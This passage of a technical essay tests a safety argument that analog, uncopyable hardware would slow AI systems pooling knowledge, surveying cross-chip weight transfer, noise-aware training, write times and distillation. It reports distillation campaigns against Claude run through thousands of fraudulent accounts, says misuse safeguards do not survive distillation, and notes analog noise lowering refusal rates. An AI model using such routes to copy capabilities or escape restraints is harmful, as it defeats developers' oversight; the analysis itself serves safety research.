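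That result is good evidence that a network can survive some physical differences, but it doesn't show that networks can move freely between analog chips. The circuit had only direct connections from inputs to outputs, so errors could not build up over many layers as they can in a language model. Pandey and colleagues also moved settings from a perfect circuit to flawed ones. Settings learned on a flawed circuit would include corrections for that circuit's particular flaws.

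All the large losses above occurred in networks that nobody had prepared for the move to another chip. Several research groups have developed training methods that avoid much of this loss. Xu and colleagues developed one, and *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022) presented an earlier one.

### Writing weights to a chip versus learning on it

In most work on analog AI, a digital computer trains the network and an analog chip only runs it. Designers of analog hardware concentrate on running models partly because this stage can account for more than 90 per cent of a widely used model's total energy and cost, as Ulmann and colleagues note. If such a chip fails, the digital original survives. The failures of language models on analog memory therefore show that transfer can be difficult, not that knowledge was trapped in the hardware.

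The argument from unique hardware fully applies only to weights learned on the chip itself. Learning on the chip also copes better with device variation, because it corrects the errors the devices produce. In *Adaptive Learning Rule for Hardware-based Deep Neural Networks Using Electronic Synapse Devices* (2017), as the spread of the devices' conductances rose from zero to the size of their average, accuracy fell only from 94.9 to 94.0 per cent with on-chip learning but fell sharply with weights computed elsewhere. In *On-Chip Learning with Memristor-Based Neural Networks* (2024), device variation still lowered accuracy, from 97.5 to 97 per cent in the easiest test and from 87 to 84 in the hardest.

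*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes training with the hardware in the loop as the most accurate way to account for a particular chip's flaws, but notes that engineers must repeat it for each chip. Starting from copied weights can shorten this training considerably. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) transferred a network trained in software to BrainScaleS, an analog system that imitates spiking neurons. After a few tens of training steps on the hardware, the network's accuracy was close to that of the software version.

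*Lock-in EP* (2026) tested how well a form of on-chip learning could repair trained weights that had been deliberately distorted. The network recovered well from a wide range of distortions, but once the distortion was larger than the trained weights could withstand, it essentially had to start training again. So whether a second chip benefits from the first chip's training depends on how different the two chips are.

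Wu and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their memristor chip processes the images, while a digital unit keeps a precise copy of the weights, computes the gradient and adds up the proposed changes. The unit adjusts a memristor only when the accumulated change is large enough for the device to register. LeNet, a small image-recognition network that occupies about 6,400 devices, reached 97.73 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.7 per cent in software. In simulations, LeNet and ResNet-18, a network that would need 22.3 million devices, lost almost no accuracy when weights trained this way were transferred to other chips. A third network lost less than 2 per cent.

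These transfers look much better than those in Xu and colleagues' simulations, but the tests differed. Wu and colleagues' simulated chips differed in the random errors made when writing the weights, and training had exposed the network to such errors. Xu and colleagues' meshes had fixed flaws, and training had fitted the settings to one mesh's flaws. Wu and colleagues also had a digital copy of the weights to transfer, which a fully mortal machine would not have.

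Developers can still share learning methods between chips that cannot share weights. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) used three BrainScaleS-2 chips that each learned to play a simple game. The researchers tuned the learning procedure separately on each chip, then tried all three versions on every chip. The chips learned the game in all nine combinations, with small differences in performance. An improvement to one chip's learning procedure could have benefited the others immediately, though each chip still had to learn the game itself.

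### Methods for learning in place

Backpropagation has to send error signals backward using the same weights that carried the input forward, and store each layer's activity until those signals arrive. Both are easy in software but hard in a circuit. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), a review published in *Nature* in 2025, compares ways around these problems.

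The simplest training method is to change one weight slightly, check whether the output improves, and repeat for every other weight. This requires no knowledge of the hardware, but the time it takes is proportional to the number of weights, which makes it too slow for large models.

Physics-aware training runs the input through the hardware, so the hardware's real flaws affect the measured error, and then uses a digital model of the hardware to estimate the gradient. The model can be imperfect as long as its estimate points in roughly the right direction. Wright, Onodera and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) and used it to train optical, mechanical and electrical systems. The method can fail if the model is too inaccurate. In Xu and colleagues' simulated mesh, physics-aware training with a model that ignored manufacturing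 errors reached only 67.7 per cent, slightly less than training entirely in software.

Forward-only methods train a network without a backward pass. In a typical version, the network processes some examples with the right label and others with a wrong one, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond differently to the two kinds. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm is one such method, and Momeni and colleagues describe its use in training optical networks. A related method, physical local learning, has worked in laboratory systems that compute with sound, microwaves and light. In software, some local learning methods have matched backpropagation on classification tasks with up to 100 categories. According to the review, it is far from clear that they can match it in hardware beyond small demonstrations.

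Equilibrium propagation and coupled learning compare a circuit's free state with a state in which the training procedure has pushed the outputs toward the right answer. In Pandey and colleagues' transistor circuits, the stored setting is a gate voltage, which controls how well a transistor conducts. It changes by

ΔV_gate = −γ × (V_pushed² − V_free²)

where V_pushed and V_free are the voltages across the transistor in the two states and γ sets the size of the step. Suppose the push raises the voltage across a transistor from 0.20 to 0.21 volts. With γ = 1 (in units that give an answer in volts), the gate voltage falls by 4.1 millivolts. The transistor then conducts slightly less well, so the voltage across it tends to be higher next time even without the push. The calculation uses only voltages at that transistor.

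Hardware versions of these circuits usually run both states at once on two nominally identical copies, so differences between the copies can cause errors in learning. When Pandey and colleagues simulated such differences along with measurement noise, accuracy on the digits fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent.

The table lists the largest tasks these sources report for each approach.

| Approach | Digital model or copy needed? | Largest tasks |
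|---|---|---|
| Memristor chip with digital gradient | Yes, a copy of the weights | Hardware: LeNet on handwritten digits. Simulation: ResNet-18 on small color photographs (Wu and colleagues) |
| Physics-aware training | Yes, an approximate model of the hardware | Optical system with 10,000 adjustable values (Momeni and colleagues) |
| Forward-only and local learning | No | Hardware: small laboratory systems using sound, microwaves and light. Software: classification with up to 100 categories (Momeni and colleagues) |
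| Equilibrium propagation and coupled learning | No | Hardware: handwritten digits on a D-Wave machine, with external memory. Simulation: a down-sampled version of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs (Momeni and colleagues). Transistor circuits: 32 devices in hardware, 13,664 in simulation (Pandey and colleagues) |

The 13,664-transistor circuit is a very small language model that reads up to seven words or punctuation marks and predicts the next one from a vocabulary of 122. On its most cautious setting, all its sentences followed the grammar of the training material, and 57 per cent were new. Physical transistor circuits of this kind have so far handled only tasks such as fitting a curve or deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

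Other research applies analog training to more conventional language models but keeps some parts digital. *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) simulated models with two to eight layers that learned to predict Shakespeare letter by letter. The models tolerated a wide range of device variation but deteriorated sharply at the highest levels. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) kept the 8 billion existing weights of Llama-3-8B fixed on the analog arrays and trained a small set of additional ones. Nearly all the model's knowledge therefore came from earlier digital training and would survive the loss of the chip.

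Momeni and colleagues conclude that no method for training physical networks has matched backpropagation's scale and performance. They say an ideal method would need no mathematical description of the hardware, would be faster and use less energy than digital training, and would tolerate or easily correct differences between copies of a chip. No known method fully meets even one of these conditions. Researchers in the field therefore see each chip's uniqueness, which the safety argument relies on, as a defect to overcome.

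Newer work has not closed the gap between analog and digital networks. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, which engineers can copy between digital chips in about a second. That is roughly 70 million times as many weights as Pandey and colleagues' largest simulated circuit has. Their circuits also adjust their settings after every example. Digital copies pool what they learn by averaging the changes from several examples, but doing this inside the circuit remains an open problem.

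## Can one set of weights be made to work on many unequal chips?

Weights fitted to one analog chip often do badly on another if engineers copy them without preparation. The safety argument holds only if copying still fails after engineers have tried to make it work. In April 2023, users of the forum LessWrong debated this in the comments on Jacob Cannell's post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), which argues that AI is unlikely to go from human-level ability to overwhelming power within days.

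One commenter wrote that the densest, fastest and most energy-efficient hardware needs analog synapses, components that each store a weight and compute with it. The commenter thought that designers who use them largely give up easy transfer of what the machine has learned. Someone conceded in reply that copying weights off such a chip might be much harder than copying a file, but estimated that a few hundred graduate students and engineers could solve the problem in a few years. If that is right, analog AI would stay uncopyable only until someone had a strong reason to do that work.

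### Getting knowledge off a chip

The reply in the *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* discussion proposed several routes, including adding connections that read the signals passing between groups of layers. These connections would take up little of the chip. A second chip could then learn to reproduce those signals one group at a time, which would give it much more to learn from than the final answers alone.

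Engineers could also train a digital network once to imitate the analog one, then write the digital network's weights to as many analog chips as they liked. This works even if nobody can read the values stored on the chips, as long as engineers can set them.

The last route is to probe the chip. Engineers would change one input at a time, record how the signals at the nearest readout point change, and calculate weights that would produce the same response. They would start with the layers closest to the input and work forward.

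The two chips that compute x₁ − x₂ show how probing works. Chip A's components have gains of 1.1 and 0.9, and chip B's have gains of 0.9 and 1.1. Copying A's settings to B gave −0.40 for the input (1, 1), where the correct answer is 0. An engineer can instead feed A the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The outputs, 1 and −1, are the weights A effectively applies, whatever its gains. The engineer then sets both of B's components to 1 and feeds it the same two inputs. The outputs, 0.9 and 1.1, are B's gains. Dividing the effective weights by these gains gives 1.111 and −0.909, the settings B would have learned for itself, and removes the error. If the measurements of B's gains are wrong by up to 1 per cent, the output for (1, 1) will still be within about 0.02 of the correct answer.

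A mortal computer in Hinton's sense learns without a good model of its own hardware, but the example shows that engineers can build such a model afterward. The same procedure works for a whole crossbar if they can reach its rows and columns. Applying a voltage to one row while holding the others at zero produces a current in each column that reveals the weight where that row and column cross, so 512 probes are enough to read a 512-by-512 grid. Deep networks are harder to probe when the only readout points are many layers apart, because each signal depends on many weights.

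The first commenter largely agreed with the reply but maintained that copying becomes more expensive as designs become more like brains, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about speed and expense. Another commenter questioned whether anyone would build hardware without circuits for reading its synapses. This commenter argued that AI developers improve a model by running many copies and combining the results in large batches, which requires precise, copyable values. Nobody in the discussion offered measurements, but research on analog chips now provides some.

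### Making a stored number mean the same thing

Engineers already deal with much of the variation between memory devices when they write the weights. They alternate pulses and readings until each device reaches its target, a method called write-and-verify that Wu and colleagues used to set their memristors. A device that responds weakly receives more pulses, so the target can be the same on every chip.

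Some error remains after the last pulse. *High Precision Close to Analog Programming of PCM Cells* reduced this error in tests on a physical 28-nanometer phase-change chip by accumulating readings during the verification step. Random reading errors partly cancel across readings, but each extra reading takes time.

Per-chip calibration corrects the circuits around the devices. For each column, engineers measure a scale a and an offset b, and the chip converts the raw output y into ay + b. If a column's output is always 5 per cent too low, a scale of 1/0.95 corrects this. But a column may contain hundreds of devices with different errors, and two numbers cannot correct them all. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) concludes that calibration alone is not enough for high accuracy, because it cannot compensate for random writing errors, noise in the readings or drift.

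Calibration and writing with verification together give analog chips something close to the common specification that makes digital copying possible. A weight of 0.5 then has nearly the same effect on each chip, and whether one set of weights works on all of them depends on how much of the remaining error the network can tolerate.

### Training for chips that nobody has measured

Training a network with errors makes it more tolerant of them. Engineers measure a sample of real devices, fit a statistical model to the measurements and use it to generate artificial errors. For example, IBM's *Inference with Analog CMO-ReRAM Statistical Model* describes a simulator based on resistive-memory arrays that the company built. The training program needs only the typical size and distribution of the flaws, not the specific flaws of any particular chip.

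In *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training on a single chip. All the chips were simulated and very small, with two photons passing through six optical channels. At each training step, their program generated 16 new chips, computed the error on each and adjusted one shared group of settings to reduce the average. They then tested the settings, without adjustment, on 1,000 chips not used in training.

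They also derived a formula for the cost of fitting one chip too closely. Let L be the average squared error on real chips of settings designed for a perfect chip, and let f be the fraction of that error that adjusting the settings can remove. For small manufacturing errors:

- average squared error on the chip used for training = (1 − f) × L
- average squared error on other chips = (1 + f) × L

Fitting the settings to one chip lowers its squared error and raises that of the other chips by the same amount on average. If the settings can cancel a chip's flaws completely, f is 1 and the squared error elsewhere doubles, so the error itself is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. This agrees with the estimate for chips with random gains. The formula also shows that when errors are small, shared training cannot bring the average squared error below L, because no single group of settings can cancel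 the different flaws of every chip.

In the simulations, shared training helped most where it could find settings that were less sensitive to flaws. At a moderate level of variation, the average error on an elementary quantum operation fell from 0.191 with single-chip training to 0.027. Another network classified banknotes as genuine or forged. At the highest variation tested, settings fitted to one chip classified at least 99.9 per cent of notes correctly on that chip but only 67.9 per cent on the others. The shared settings reached 93.7 per cent. The quantum operations did much worse at that level, with average errors above 0.5 for every training method, because they require an accurate output and not just the right choice between two labels. Shared training also helped less when it relied on a wrong assumption about how errors in different components were related.

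*Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* reports a stronger result for photonic networks. After one round of training that accounted for errors, the networks matched the performance of ideal hardware on chips with errors up to five times larger than current manufacturing tolerances. The paper trains only once because nobody could retrain each of millions of devices.

### Language models that tolerate analog noise

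Until recently, most of the evidence came from small networks. IBM's *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* retrained image, speech and text networks so that they matched ordinary digital accuracy when run on a simulated crossbar. Büchel and colleagues note that researchers had confirmed such methods on physical chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights.

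Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, extended the approach to two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with more than 3 billion and about 1 billion weights. They had no access to the original training data, so they let each model generate 20 billion tokens of text and trained a new version to imitate the original's predictions on it. During this training they added random errors to the weights:

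W_noisy = W + γ × W_max × τ

Here W_max is the largest weight leading to the same output, τ is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.02 or 0.03. Suppose W_max is 0.8, γ is 0.02 and τ is 1. A weight of 0.5 then becomes 0.516, while a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.026, a much larger change in proportion.

The training program also clipped unusually large weights, and this helped more than the added noise did. A crossbar has to fit its weights into a fixed range of conductances, so one very large weight forces all the others into the low end, where errors are large compared with the values. If clipping halves the largest weight, each unclipped weight can use twice as much conductance.

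The researchers simulated the errors that occur when weights are written to a 64-core phase-change chip. They repeated each test ten times with new random errors, as if they had written the same weights to ten chips. Phi-3-mini averaged 70.0 on nine benchmarks in digital form. With the simulated errors, the unmodified model averaged 62.0 and the retrained model 66.2. For Llama-3.2-1B, the corresponding scores were 45.5, 35.7 and 40.9.

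Retraining also made the copies more alike. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the unmodified Phi-3-mini averaged 58.5 per cent with a spread of 8.1 points between repetitions, while the retrained version averaged 71.4 per cent with a spread of 1.0. A developer could therefore predict fairly well how the retrained model would score on another chip.

Simulated writing errors also lowered the share of harmful requests that unmodified Phi-3-mini refused, from 82 per cent when the model was in digital form to 73 per cent. The retrained model's rate hardly changed, going from 81.5 to 80.7 per cent. Analog copies of a model that has not been retrained could therefore differ in how safely they behave as well as in how much they know.

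Retraining Phi-3-mini took 96 older Nvidia chips about 230 hours, or roughly 22,000 chip-hours. Since the result isn't specific to one analog chip, the developer only has to retrain once, whether it makes ten copies or a million. The retrained model also runs on digital hardware with its weights rounded to four bits, where it scored 66.6. So keeping a digital master copy, as in the LessWrong reply, is standard practice here, and the master can also be a working model.

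These results look far better than those in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, where unmodified language models scored close to chance in most settings a day after programming. Drift may explain part of the difference, because the main benchmark scores from Büchel and colleagues include errors in writing the weights to the chip but not a day of drift. In smaller tests with drift and reading noise, their retrained model again held up much better than the original.

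*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about language models on physical analog hardware. Most language models write one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens, so an early error affects everything that follows. Diffusion language models instead start with a masked passage and refine it over several rounds. In measurements that ran partly on a cluster of 16 analog flash-memory chips, diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much error in their weights as models that write one token at a time. The researchers tested only tolerance to noise and did not move a model trained on one cluster to another. But the result suggests that the choice of model, as well as better hardware, can make copying easier.

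No experiment described here used a model close in size to the largest digital models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies of large language models used only 1 to 3 billion weights. Later work has reached 8 billion and 14 billion, which is still less than 2% of a trillion.

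### Adjusting a copy after it arrives

Engineers can also train a copy briefly on its new chip, which took only a few tens of steps for the small BrainScaleS network. Retraining every weight of a language model would take much longer, so researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the large weight matrix W fixed and adds two narrow ones:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

Training changes only A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow side of A and B is 16, W contains about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together contain about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many.

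*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) used this method to prepare Llama 3.1 8B for analog noise. Accuracy on a reasoning task rose from 38.0 to 70.7 per cent, about 15 points below the digital version after training. The gap before training was nearly 30 points, so the digital version must have improved too. Part of the analog model's gain therefore probably came from practice at the task rather than greater tolerance of noise. Li and colleagues improved this kind of training on simulated analog hardware by reshaping the inputs so that limited precision and noise distorted them less.

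The table compares the results. The last column gives the digital model's score or, for the banknote network, the score on the chip used for training.

| Method | Network and hardware | Unprepared copy | Prepared copy | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and clipping in training (Büchel and colleagues) | Phi-3-mini, simulated phase-change memory | 62.0 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Noise and clipping in training (Büchel and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B, simulated phase-change memory | 35.7 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
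| Training on many simulated chips (Bashir and colleagues) | Banknote network, simulated photonic chips | 67.9 | 93.7 | At least 99.9 |
| Low-rank adapters (*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*) | Llama 3.1 8B with analog noise | 38.0 | 70.7 | About 86, after training |

Adapters could also help analog machines pool what they learn. Suppose a thousand chips hold nearly the same large matrix and keep their adapters in ordinary digital memory. The chips could then average changes to the adapters, much as digital copies average changes to all their weights, without anyone rewriting the analog devices. They could share only what fits in the adapters, and each chip might also need a small private adapter to correct for its own flaws. These experiments did not test such a system, but it combines parts that already exist.

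Premise 2 therefore looks weak for the analog hardware engineers are now building. One set of weights can work on many chips, though small language models lose several points, and often more on hard tasks. But these experiments all start with digital weights, so they show only that a known model can be written to many chips. Retrieving a large model that one chip has learned in place is a different problem, and the reply's optimism about it remains untested.

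### How long would a trillion analog weights take?

To pool their learning continually, machines need copying to be fast as well as accurate. For a rough estimate, suppose writing and checking one device takes 10 microseconds. The true figure depends on the type of memory and the precision required, but if each device takes ten times as long, every entry in the table is ten times larger.

| Number of devices | One at a time | 1,000 at once | 1 million at once |
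|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 trillion | 116 days | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |

The time depends mainly on how many devices engineers can write at once, and a very large model would fill many chips that could be written in parallel. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) presents an analog flash-memory design that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimeter. At that density, a trillion weights would cover about 0.2 square meters, or about 2,100 chips of 100 square millimeters each. If every chip could write 500 devices at once, writing the whole model would take about 10 seconds. Adding more writing circuits would use more space and power, which would reduce the advantage of analog hardware.

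Ten seconds is longer than the 1.2 seconds Licker and colleagues took to move a trillion digital weights, but it would be fast enough for many purposes. Cursor updates its coding model about every five hours, and a 10-second pause in each cycle would hardly matter. A write time of 2.8 hours would take up more than half the cycle, and one of 116 days would make frequent pooling impossible. Training requires faster writes. If a step takes one second and the machines synchronize every 24 steps, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, 10 seconds of writing would take up 29 per cent of the total time. If they synchronized after every step, they would spend 10 of every 11 seconds writing.

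Small updates are also difficult to store, because an analog device may have only a limited number of levels. With 16 levels from 0 to 1, the levels are about 0.067 apart, so a change of 0.01 is too small to store. Li and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, add up small changes until they are large enough to write. This also reduces the number of writes, but it requires extra memory for the running totals.

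Frequent rewriting can also wear out the hardware. A flash-memory cell that survives 100,000 rewrites would last 57 years if it were updated every five hours, but only 39 days if it were updated every 34 seconds, as in the example of synchronized training.

Engineers also have to measure the chips, but not for every update. If they measure each chip against one common standard, a thousand chips need only a thousand calibrations, rather than one for each of the 499,500 pairs. A computer can then translate a weight change from any chip to any other with one multiplication per weight, as in the subtraction example. The table of gains for a trillion components would contain a trillion numbers, and drift would gradually make it out of date. Continual pooling becomes impractical when the chips drift faster than engineers can measure them.

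### Where copying would remain hard

These estimates assume that engineers can reach each crossbar and set each device. Without internal readout points, they would have to infer the weights from the machine's final outputs. Suppose the machine has a trillion weights, and each probe takes a millisecond and returns 1,000 numbers. Getting one measurement per unknown weight would take at least a billion probes, or 12 days. Repeating each probe 100 times to reduce noise would take more than three years, and a machine that kept learning would change in that time. The engineers would also still have to solve the resulting equations.

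Some brain-like hardware would also be hard to write to. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster describe self-assembling nanowire networks whose connections change with use. They say the main obstacle to using nanowires for AI is controlling these changes. Even a perfect list of one network's connections would be of little use to an engineer who could not set the connections of another. This supports the first commenter's point that copying gets harder as designs become more brain-like, although the same lack of control makes the hardware difficult to train.

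*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes analog machines with the model built permanently into the hardware. The aim is to run far larger models using much less energy by giving up the ability to reprogram them. A manufacturer could copy such a model by building another machine from the same design, so the original knowledge would not be confined to one device. But the machines could not add one another's later discoveries to their built-in weights, so they would have to store new knowledge elsewhere, such as in written notes or a small digital network attached to each machine.

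## How much can machines teach each other through outputs alone?

Even if nobody could read or set an analog machine's weights, other machines could learn from its answers. The safety argument holds only if this kind of teaching is slow. Its speed depends on what the teacher sends and how much work the student has to do to absorb it.

### How a student imitates a teacher

To predict the next token (usually a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate step picks one. Distillation adjusts a student network's weights until its probabilities resemble a teacher network's on the same text.

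In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the method of distillation. They wrote that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a different network could have the same knowledge. They proposed thinking of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular network.

The student's training minimizes this loss:

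L = −Σ p_i × log q_i

Here p_i is the teacher's probability for word i, q_i is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when q_i equals p_i for every word. Each training step pushes the student's score for a word up or down in proportion to p_i − q_i.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and only four words could follow. The student gives each a probability of 0.25. The last two columns compare the push on each word when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for all four words with the push when it is trained only on the word the teacher picked, "sofa".

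| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the whole table | Push from "sofa" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| chair | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| floor | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| ceiling | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

The student learns at once from the whole table that cats sleep on chairs and not on ceilings, but the chosen word alone pushes it away from both equally. The chosen words would eventually average out to the teacher's table, but estimating the 30 per cent for "chair" to within about one percentage point would take about 2,100 samples.

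A very confident teacher is less informative, because the useful differences are among tiny probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Another 2 might have these the other way around. The ratios reveal which 2s look like 3s, but such small numbers barely affect the loss. The remedy is to divide each score z by a temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities:

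q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

If 2, 3 and 7 were the only options, a temperature of 20 would turn the first image's probabilities into about 54, 27 and 19 per cent. The teacher and student both use the high temperature during training, and the student returns to a temperature of 1 afterward.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the probabilities the large one gave to each digit, it made 74 errors, which closed 91 per cent of the gap. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its reluctance to answer "3", it recognized 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images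 of other digits.

In another experiment that bears directly on merging, they trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random starting weights, averaged their output probabilities, and trained a single student to match the average. The student kept more than 80 per cent of the accuracy gained by combining the ten. Averaging outputs works even when the networks' weights don't match, whereas averaging the weights of two separately trained networks can destroy what both have learned, as the two-unit example showed.

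### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton often compares the two kinds of sharing in bits. In an interview with the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that digital copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weight changes. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks, puts the information in a sentence at about 100 bits. By these figures, one weight exchange carries as much information as ten billion sentences, a much larger advantage than the "millions of times" in his Bristol abstract.

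The figure for a sentence is plausible. It works out to 5 bits per word for a 20-word sentence, and so few are enough because a reader can partly predict each word from the ones before. But machines can also send a full table of probabilities for every word that could come next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 16 bits per probability, one table takes 1.6 million bits, while naming the chosen word takes at most 17. A teacher that sent its tables for 625,000 words, about as much text as six or seven novels, would send a trillion bits. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could carry them in 2.5 seconds.

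The student may not need most of those bits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied how much of the teacher's table a small language model received. The student wrote passages of text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for the next word at every position. The researchers gave the teacher a preference for bears and measured how much of it the student picked up. The transfer was strongest when the student received probabilities for only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely words out of 50,304. Thirty words with their probabilities fit in about 1,000 bits, roughly a thousandth of the full table. The result concerns one narrow preference, and general ability may need more of the table.

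Weight changes are redundant too. Suppose one digital copy reads a million words and computes changes to a trillion weights. A second copy with the same starting weights could compute the same changes from the same words. At 5 bits per word, the words contain about 5 million bits, so the changes can't give the second copy more information than that, although sending them takes a trillion bits or more. The changes are less redundant when they come from far more reading, since 200 billion words would contain a trillion bits.

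The extra bits save work because a copy that receives finished weight changes only has to add them to its own weights, while a student that receives text or tables has to train on them. Hinton is right that weight sharing is much faster, but the main reason is that the receiver avoids this training. Faster links between analog machines would therefore do little to close the gap, and faster learning or a better choice of what to teach would do more.

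*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (May 2026) shows how much the choice of lesson can matter. It describes a method called ROPD, which grades a student's attempts against written criteria. With a Qwen model of 30 billion weights as the teacher and one of 4 billion as the student, ROPD matched a rival distillation method's best score on a set of competition mathematics problems. It used 1,600 samples instead of 15,400 and took 5.5 hours instead of 34.4. The full training cost about $1,500 in fees for calls to other models. Cursor's cycle for updating its coding model takes about as long as ROPD's 5.5 hours, so for a narrow skill and a small student, teaching through outputs can already keep pace with a commercial system that shares weights.

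### How much of the teacher's ability gets through

Companies that sell access to their best models usually hide the probability tables, so outsiders can distill those models only through text, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes. That text may include the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. The table shows mathematics test results from two experiments that used text alone.

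| Student | Test | Training text | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K (school problems) | Questions and answers | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K (school problems) | Reasoning from three commercial models | 0.8 | 51.8 to 54.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH (harder problems) | Questions and answers | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH (harder problems) | Reasoning from three commercial models | 1.0 | 12.1 to 16.3 |
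| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | Teacher's full responses | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | Teacher's answers without reasoning | 68.4 | 31.4 |

The Llama results come from *The Distillation Game* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as teachers. The student made very large gains on GSM8K, the easier test, but small ones on the harder test, where training on the teachers' reasoning added at most five points over training on answers alone. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from learning to write out steps at all, since the student's score of below 1 per cent before training suggests that it hardly attempted the task in the expected form.

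The Qwen results come from *DistillGuard* (2026), where the student was a 14-billion-weight model from the same family as the teacher. The student already did well and gained almost nothing. Training it on answers alone made it much worse, probably because it stopped working problems through. To pass on a skill, a teacher model has to include its reasoning steps, which makes each training example longer.

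A teacher can also improve a student without changing the student's weights. In *D-Skill* (2026), a program compares how the teacher and student handled the same tasks, writes a lesson from each comparison, and merges the lessons into one document, which the student reads before each new task. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the teacher and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as the student, the document closed 83.4 per cent of the performance gap between them on spreadsheet tasks. A similar document closed 94.6 per cent of the gap on ALFWorld, a simulated household. Producing the spreadsheet document from 99 training tasks cost $3.28.

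Such a document is easy to send to a thousand machines, and none of them needs to train on it. But each machine has to read it every time and must already be able to follow the instructions. Luna is a capable model that lacked some know-how, but the same document would do little for Llama-3.2-3B. A library of such documents covering everything a large model knows would be far too long to read before each task.

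### Rivals that copy models at scale

The largest attempts to learn from another model's outputs have been hostile. In February 2026, Anthropic, the US maker of the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's responses without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax, one of the three companies, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

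*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's later *Threat intelligence report September 2026* put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million. It also attributed over 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot and over 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek.

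If an exchange averages 1,000 words at 5 bits each, the 151 million exchanges contained about 0.76 trillion bits. By Hinton's measure, the biggest distillation campaign Anthropic has detected transferred slightly less information in three months than digital copies share in one exchange of weights. The campaign was apparently still worth the effort. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and write that it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training.

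None of this evidence measures how much of Claude's ability reached the other models. Anthropic has a commercial interest, the agencies don't give figures for the time or money saved, and the accused companies also train on other data and do their own research. But so many companies probably wouldn't go to such lengths if training on Claude's outputs didn't help. Claude's weights never left Anthropic's control in these campaigns, so the other companies could no more copy them than they could copy the weights in an analog chip.

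Machines that learn from each other's outputs might also come to share abilities without sharing restraints. Anthropic reports that its safeguards against misuse do not transfer to distilled models. Its research found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

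### Traits that pass through unrelated data

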